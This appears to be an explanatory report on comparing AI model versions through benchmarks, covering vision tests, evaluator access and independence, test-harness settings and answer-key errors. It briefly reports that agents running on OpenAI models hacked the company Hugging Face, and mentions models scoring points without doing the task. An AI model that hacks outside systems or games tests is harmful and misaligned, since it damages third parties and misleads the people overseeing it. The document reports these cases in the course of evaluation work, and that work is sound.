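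EnigmaEval is also extremely hard. Its puzzles come from puzzle hunts, in which teams spend hours or days working out what to do with a page of pictures, word fragments and diagrams. When it came out in early 2025, the best model solved about 7% of the easier puzzles and none of the harder ones. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, keeps a leaderboard for it. A model can fail because it misreads a picture, misses a pun or gives up too early. The benchmark therefore tests persistence and wordplay at least as much as vision, and it provides the weakest evidence about vision of the five benchmarks.

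### Easy pictures and hard ones

Scores on other vision tests vary widely with the task. In November 2026, Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89.4% over five tasks, including counting and reading printed text. Roboflow sells computer-vision software, and the tasks resemble what its customers need. A month earlier, iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) reported a best score of 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a new benchmark from Scale Labs and a startup called Elorian.

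Humanity's Sixth Sense has 522 questions about things people take in at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who holds the real authority in a room. People scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. iXBT's claim that the best score is barely better than random choice is doubtful, because half of the 25 models scored below 31%, and models rarely do much worse than guessing.

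The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a benchmark with 22 types of task. On counting three-dimensional blocks, the best model scored 20.5% and people scored 100%. On tracing lines through their crossings, Gemini scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero. An average over such tasks can rise because a new version has learned one narrow skill.

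Some of these basic failures have since become rarer. In June 2026, *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's best models had failed to solve. Its tester still judged the two newer models' geometric reasoning to be about as good as a young child's.

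Epoch AI has a test closer to everyday use, in which models look for mistakes in IKEA furniture assembly. Stewart reports that models have become much better at it. A mistake can be as small as a panel facing the wrong way, so the test requires some of the same skills as ERQA and SpatialViz-Bench, but its results are easier for an outsider to interpret.

### Does the model need the picture?

A question that comes with a picture doesn't necessarily test vision. If the text mentions a patient's age and symptoms, a model may be able to name the disease without the scan. The wording of the options can also reveal the answer, or the question may have been in the model's training data.

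Evaluators can check whether a vision benchmark depends on its images by running it again with the images removed and everything else unchanged. The prompt should tell the model to answer anyway, because a model that doesn't guess will score close to zero and make the images seem more necessary than they are. On four-option questions, a score well above 25% means that the text contains clues to some of the answers. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, found that models could answer up to 70% of the questions in some vision benchmarks without the image. It released a cleaned collection drawn from 33 datasets.

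A version comparison requires testing both models with and without the pictures. Suppose the older version scores 60% with the pictures and 40% without them, and the newer one scores 70% and 55%. The score with pictures has risen by 10 points, but the score without them has risen by 15, so there is no evidence that the newer version sees better, and its gain may come from knowing more.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made MMMU-Pro by applying this check to their earlier test, MMMU, which consists of university-level questions with diagrams, charts, medical images and sheet music. They gave the questions without images to four text-only models, ten times each, and removed any question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times. Then they raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. They also produced a second form of the test in which the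 entire question appears inside a screenshot or photograph, so that the model has to read it from the picture.

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU and 51.9% on MMMU-Pro, which leaves out questions that text models from 2024 could answer without the images. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 78.4% on MMMU-Pro. Later models know more, so they may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the images too. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test with the images removed for each new version.

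Replacing the image with a written description tests whether a model fails because it cannot see or because it cannot reason. Khoja and Hiscott describe this comparison on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. With a text version of the problems, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher than with the images, and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott take this as evidence that perception is the bottleneck. It probably is, but the text version also makes the reasoning easier, because whoever wrote the description has already decided which features of the shapes matter.

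In one experiment, ARC-AGI puzzles became much harder for models when an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic, a change people would hardly notice. A larger grid is also a longer input, which weakens this as evidence about perception.

### Which has risen faster

GPT-4o and GPT-5 came out 15 months apart, and both have scores on several of these tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
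|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (2024 papers, then 2025 papers) | 12% | 94.6% | – |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | under 2% | 26.3% | – |
| MMMU-Pro | 51.9% | 78.4% | – |
| ERQA | 46.0% | 65.7% | – |
| SPACE (subset) | 43.8% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| MindCube | 38.8% | 59.7% | about 95% |

The scores come from different testers with different settings, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. The AIME score rose far more than any vision score, but the FrontierMath score rose about as much as the SPACE and MMMU-Pro scores. A model's gain in points depends heavily on how hard the test is, so comparing one mathematics benchmark with one perception benchmark could show a larger gain in either subject. GPT-5 closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4o's score and the human score on SPACE, and a little over a third of it on MindCube.

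*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores mathematics and vision out of 10 points each. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and vision from 0 to 4. By this measure, the two gains differ less than GPT-5's final scores do.

The newest results show more clearly that models do better at mathematics than at perception. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but got just over half of the questions right on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a scene-reading test that most people find easy. Part of this gap comes from the age of the tests, since Tier 4 is older and its scores also started very low. It will take about another year to see whether models need longer to reach high scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense than they did on Tier 4.

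Researchers disagree about whether ordinary engineering will keep closing the gap in vision. Khoja and Hiscott expect it to, and the rises on SPACE and MindCube support them. According to iXBT, Scale Labs concluded from its test that more reasoning cannot make up for the limits of the underlying vision system. It attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to models missing visual cues and 5% to faulty logic. Giving the models more computation per answer did not help and sometimes made them less accurate. But the experiment varied how much computation existing models used, so it does not show how much a later version would gain from better training on images.

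## Getting access and staying independent of the developer

Most of the best models run only on their developers' computers, so outside evaluators depend on the developer whose claims they are checking to decide what they may use, and when. Sometimes the developer also pays for the test or has a say in what the evaluators publish.

### Routes to a model

Evaluators most commonly get access through the public API. Anyone can pay for it, so evaluators test a model that customers can use, and other people can repeat the test. But testing can't start before release day, and developers of reasoning models often return only a summary of the model's reasoning. Safety filters and refusals also interfere with some tests. On questions about hacking or biology, a newer version may score lower than an older one because it refuses more often, not because it knows less.

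Developers also withdraw old models from their APIs. Anthropic withdrew both models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own API in October 2025, so a comparison with a new Claude has to rely mostly on scores from before then. Evaluators can keep a copy of models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama family.

Some developers give chosen evaluators a model before its release, as happened when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can then have results ready on launch day, but they depend on the developer's goodwill and may be testing an unfinished model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that to make a reliable judgment it would need the final deployed model and the chance to do its own extra training on it. That post also describes METR's later dealings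 with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, with no firm commitment to access.

Government bodies also test models before release, under voluntary agreements. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared it with the first. Government testers sometimes get a version with safeguards switched off, which lets them measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

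Evaluators get the widest access by working with a company's internal systems. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning text, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Comparing two released versions on a mathematics benchmark doesn't require such access. It matters more for measuring dangerous abilities, spotting cheating and evaluating models that the public can't yet use.

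### When the tested model is not the released one

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score in Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this model to appeal to voters. When Arena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but anyone who copied only the name and rank got a false picture of the public one.

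OpenAI's o3 is a less clear case. The preview from December 2024 did much better on ARC-AGI-1 than the o3 that OpenAI released the following April, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that the two were different models. The score also dropped on FrontierMath, where OpenAI had announced about 25% for the preview and Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computation, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. The change of model probably explains some of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much.

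An evaluator can guard against this by labelling pre-release scores as such and running the test again on the public model. This costs more, and the second score usually comes out after the press has covered the launch. Still, a test of the public model exposed the problem with Llama 4.

### When the developer pays for the test

When Epoch AI published FrontierMath, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. It first acknowledged the funding in its paper on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 launch, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

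The funding also gave OpenAI ownership of the problems and access to most of them and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. There is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from having a test without training on it, for example by choosing the settings or candidate model that scores best.

Epoch AI then created a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get. When it built Tier 4, it withheld 20 problems from OpenAI entirely. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20 and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If leaked answers had raised its score, it should have done better on the 28. This result is reassuring, though the samples are small and the two groups may not be equally hard.

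Some funding threatens an evaluator's independence more than other funding. Google DeepMind paid for the research paper behind Epoch AI's capability index, but Epoch AI kept the index, which relies on many benchmarks made by others, so Google DeepMind has much less influence than it would if it owned the questions. Anthropic has offered money to outside groups to build evaluations, including tests of advanced capabilities, according to The Stack. The ownership of a company that makes benchmarks can also change. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, a few months after Scale helped create Humanity's Last Exam, on which Meta's models compete with other developers' models.

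### When the developer limits what is published

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how fast its models were improving and how much of that speed came from the company's own use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time people and roughly fifteen interviews.

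METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

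METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's published documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR used internal data on newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed in a similar way. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave an estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

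According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered, but it wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

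The redactions probably do the most harm to METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Published benchmark scores give some support to the claim that progress has sped up, but they are little evidence of why. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. Because this was a possible conflict of interest, a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

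Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and so increase the risks METR worries about. This is a serious reason for some secrecy, but McCandlish represents the company under review.

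Several weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on evaluators' private judgment. She wrote that the science of these risks is young and that nobody can develop good standards from opaque verdicts. METR's results support her point, since different reasonable methods gave answers from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old rate. Other researchers would want to try their own methods on the same data.

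### What the safeguards cost

Evaluators can refuse developers' money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it uses access and free tokens from the companies it tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An evaluator that paid for everything would be more independent but might have to run fewer tests or repeat them less often.

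Editorial control is harder to secure, because a developer can respond to criticism by giving less access next time. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR more access later that year. But when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, they edited their report's tone and emphasis after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders had affected how they drafted and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

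An evaluator who tests through an API sends every held-out question to the developer's servers, so the questions' secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to store or use them. Evaluators can easily disclose their funders if the contract allows it. Although disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, it lets readers take the conflict into account, which nobody could do with FrontierMath in its first weeks.

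An evaluator that holds confidential material also has to protect it. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

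In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their key findings without the companies' editorial control. OpenAI promised evaluators editorial independence a few days later. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation but didn't specify how it should work. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions, such as broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

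At first, the companies offered less in negotiations than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (The Indian Express carried the story). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

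On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remained off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Right to publish | Example |
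|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | – |
| 3 | Access similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under this arrangement. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms are stricter for Anthropic than those of the acceleration study, a separate project in which the company could redact anything non-public. How much they matter will depend on the categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and evaluators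 need that kind of information to explain why models are improving faster.

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards this gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report. Someone comparing two released models can mostly avoid the problem by using the public API. Embedded evaluators could help with such comparisons by checking before launch that the model behind the advertised scores is the one customers will get.

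## Fixing the test conditions so that versions can be compared

An evaluator with access to both versions still has to choose the prompt, the amount of reasoning, the tools and the software used to run them. Any of these choices can change a score, sometimes by more than the difference between the versions, and published scores often come without a full description of them. Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic reported 65%, and the difference is unexplained.

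### The exact model and the company serving it

The evaluator should call each model by its full identifier and write down the date. Published tables are often less specific. For example, in ARC Prize's *Results*, an overview of scores, the row for GPT-6 covers three models (Astra, Sol and Luna) with one score per test.

For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the identifier is not enough to fix the test conditions, because many companies serve the same model. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, published by The Decoder, reports that Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. The model scored around 80% through two of them and below 40% through two others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that some providers rejected requests when they were busy, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch AI counted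 these errors as wrong answers in the experiment but normally clears them before it publishes a score, so its regular results should not vary this much. Providers also served newer models worse than established ones, so a test in launch week is likely to understate a new version's capability.

Even within a developer's own service, a model's score can depend on which interface the evaluator uses. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer Responses API gave results up to 3% better on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated user.

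### Prompt wording and temperature

Evaluators run even a benchmark as simple as GPQA Diamond in different ways. Epoch AI compared four widely used testing programs and found that only some of their prompts told the model to reason step by step. Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word, also varied. One program set it to 0, which makes the model nearly always pick the most likely word, two set it to 0.5, and one set it to 1.

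Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the test with different prompts and temperatures. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 answers on 198 questions. Epoch AI did not consider the differences statistically significant, because scores varied by a similar amount when it repeated the test without changing anything. Prompt and temperature probably matter little for a modern reasoning model on a multiple-choice test. But if one table lists 74% for one model and another table lists 80% for a different model, the gap is almost no evidence of which model is better.

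Older models are more sensitive to the prompt. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, ten points below guessing, because of how it formatted its answers. When a newer version is compared with one that old, part of its gain may only be better formatting.

### Reasoning effort and the budget

More reasoning usually raises scores, though the size of the gain depends on the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its "high" setting and 90.4% at "max", according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize had time to run the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at "high", so its score of 30.2% may be lower than it could have reached. Comparing that score with a later Claude's score at "max" would favor the later model. Testing models from different companies at settings with the same name doesn't ensure that they use the same amount of reasoning either, since each developer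 decides how much "high" means.

Limits on tokens, time and money can also lower a model's score. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit for that question. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needed more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly, and some providers allowed fewer. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI sets limits high enough that models reach them only when something has gone wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop. It reminds the model of its remaining budget after every step and, if the model exceeds the budget, scores the work done so far.

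Time limits penalise slow models. The Center for AI Safety allowed 100 minutes per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, and published how many processors and how much memory it used. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, the Chinese developer Z.ai adjusted the time limit to each model's speed and reported the number of tasks solved, while OpenAI reported a percentage. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, the technology company noze points out that the two sets of results cannot be compared, although both are from ExploitGym.

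### Tools and the harness

The harness matters most when a task takes a model many steps. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the harness the most influential choice in setting up a benchmark.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give a more extreme case. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with the Agentless harness. Some models often called the tools incorrectly and so failed the task, whether or not they could have fixed the bug. GPT-4o scored 23% with one harness and 33.2% with another, a difference as large as the gain from many new versions.

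A benchmark's harness can also change while its name stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the earlier results from its default graph, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records the change in a dated log. Anyone who had compared an old version's January score with a new version's March score would have attributed gains from the upgrade to the new model.

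The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests all models on SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, a plain harness that offers only a command line. To check it, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these scores:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
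| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 beat the much smaller nano by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 but 4 points behind it in the developers' figures. GPT-5 scored 25 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, while GPT-5.4 scored only 4 points lower. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is therefore about 21 points larger in Terminus-2. Much of the apparent improvement in coding in Terminus-2, the plain harness, may come from GPT-5.4 working better without Codex.

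The harness sometimes affects token use more than success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points for a given model, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Tools can change the task a model is being tested on. ARC Prize normally runs models without code execution or web search, and discloses any exception. In a separate trial, it let GPT-6 Astra run code while playing ARC-AGI-3's games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote programs that found the route, worked out the combat rules and predicted where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

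### How many attempts count

Evaluators who repeat a test may average the runs to get a steadier estimate of how often a model succeeds, or they may count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The second method gives a higher score, which keeps rising with more attempts.

On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra leads by 32.1 points on the first attempt and 30.5 within four, but comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's first-attempt score would give a lead of 43.3. Brand and Denain recommend the single-attempt score because it is closer to what people get from a coding tool. Some harnesses write several solutions internally and submit the one they rate best, so even a single-attempt score can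 reflect several tries.

### Refusals and fallback answers

A model may refuse a question, or a safety filter may block it. The evaluator can then mark the question wrong, leave it out, or accept an answer from a fallback model, a second model that takes over in such cases. Marking unanswered questions wrong shows what a customer would get. Leaving them out comes closer to measuring ability, but the two versions may then be scored on different questions, so a fair comparison covers only the questions both answered.

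According to noze, if one of Astra's safety checks pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user is asked to review it, but in the API the task stops. An automated test through the API would lose that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists one Claude entry as "Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)", which means that a second model may have supplied some of the answers, and readers would also need to know how many.

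Developers, like government testers, sometimes test models with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI's highest hacking scores for Astra come from a model without its normal safeguards, while the released version refuses to write an exploit that demonstrates a vulnerability. Those scores are evidence of what the underlying model can do, but customers can't reproduce them.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

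In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. OpenAI investigated and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

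OpenAI reran Sol with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One kept the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, replaced a long conversation with a summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all API users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each provider used different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison also lacks parity, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the hidden ones.

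When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the hidden games in two harnesses and published both sets of results the same day. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize reported these scores and costs (the costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

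| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

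The best score is 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. With its memory features on and its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still did far better than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra was already close to the maximum score. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse at "low" than at "none", which may be chance because ARC Prize runs each test once. ARC Prize's policy also limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more.

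Astra scored 62.7% when it received the same information in the same way as the other models, so ARC Prize treats that score as the comparable one. ARC Prize also says that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what users of OpenAI's products would see.

The gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore from 7.8% to 62.7%. The comparison that spread was 7.8% to 99.9%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made that comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cited 99.9% as evidence that the model had saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize's policy promises a clear label for each harness, but even its results overview lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 30.16% for Opus 5 in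 one column without harness labels.

### The same conditions for all, or each model at its best?

Identical test conditions keep other people's engineering out of the comparison. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to TNW. The model was the same, so the gain came from Nvidia's work. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence in a purpose-built system. Tuning a harness for each model also makes it tempting to keep adjusting it until the score goes up.

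But identical conditions can still favor some models over others. A harness that discards reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on it. CAIS's plain command line lowered GPT-5's score by 25 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 did better in it than in Anthropic's own tests. People playing ARC-AGI-3 remember what they were just thinking, so the Provider Adapter is in one respect closer to the human baseline conditions.

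Testing each model at its best makes most sense when the question is what a version can do at all. It is a serious mistake for a safety tester to underestimate a model's hacking ability because of a poor harness. But a model's best score depends on how hard someone has looked for good settings. Developers do this for new models at launch, while few people go back to find better settings for the version being replaced. TNW reported that Fortune had found OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra launch post after publication. One change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 5.5% to 11.5% by using a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

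For each benchmark, Epoch AI's capability index uses a model's highest score across reasoning efforts and providers, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date, so different versions of GPT-4o stay separate. Using the highest score prevents one badly chosen setting from lowering a model's result. But a model tested in more settings has more chances of a lucky high score, and its best results may come from settings that no one would use together. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this by treating each reasoning effort as a separate test-taker, so Claude Fable 5 has four entries there and one in Epoch AI's index.

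The most convincing evidence that one version is more capable than another is a gain that appears both when the two share a plain harness and when each runs in its developer's own. If the gain is much larger in one setup than in the other, as it was between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the evaluator should report both figures. If there is only enough money for one setup, the shared harness is the better choice, because the harness is then at least not a difference between the two tests.

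### Score against cost

Many evaluators now report the cost of each score, so they don't have to choose one reasoning effort as the right one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and connects the points for the same model at different efforts. Readers can then see whether a new version scores higher at the same cost or only at a higher cost.

In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1, with fallback, cost $7.63. Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its price per token was 2.5 times Sol's, but it cost only about 60% more per task because it used fewer tokens. At low effort, Astra cost $0.82 per task. At each of Astra's effort settings, no other model offered a higher score for the same cost or less.

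Developers often charge much less for text that a model has already processed, and OpenAI takes 90% off for Astra. The agent leaderboard in Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaves out such discounts, so its costs can be far higher than a customer's bill. Prices also change for commercial reasons, so tokens and time are a useful check on cost. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the tasks in a harness called Mini-SWE-agent, using 1.09 million tokens, $1.29 and nearly ten minutes per task.

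### What a report must state

Epoch AI comes close to a full statement of conditions for SWE-bench Verified. It publishes the prompt, tools, token limits and a log of changes, and explains why it runs only 484 of the 500 tasks. A report that compares two versions should give the following for both:

- the full model identifier, the test date, and the company and API that served the model
- the benchmark's version, the number of tasks run and the reason for leaving any out
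- the complete prompt, including any system prompt, and how the software extracted and marked answers
- the temperature and reasoning effort, with a note if customers can't buy that setting
- limits on tokens, time and money, and how unfinished tasks counted
- the tools available, especially web search and code execution
- the harness and its version, and what it lets the model remember between steps
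- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
- the number of refusals, how they counted, and the share of answers that came from a fallback model
- the tokens and cost per task, with the prices and discounts used
- every condition that differed between the two versions

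## Checking the test and the answers: errors, leaked questions and cheating

An evaluator can run two versions under identical conditions and still get misleading scores. The answer key may contain errors, the questions may have leaked into the training data, or a model may score points without doing the task. These errors mostly hide progress, because a capable model loses points for correct answers. Leaked questions and cheating make a new version look better than it is.

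### Wrong answer keys in FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it allowed for a 10% error rate to be safe, and estimated that another 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

In spring 2026, Epoch AI used AI to help recheck the FrontierMath problems. It reported in a May 11 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right, but held back new scores until people had checked the problems thoroughly. It released a second version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, an error rate of 42%, which left 338 problems. Many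 of the problems that had seemed out of reach in October probably had a wrong answer key.

Stewart reports that all scores were higher on the new version and that the models' ranking stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

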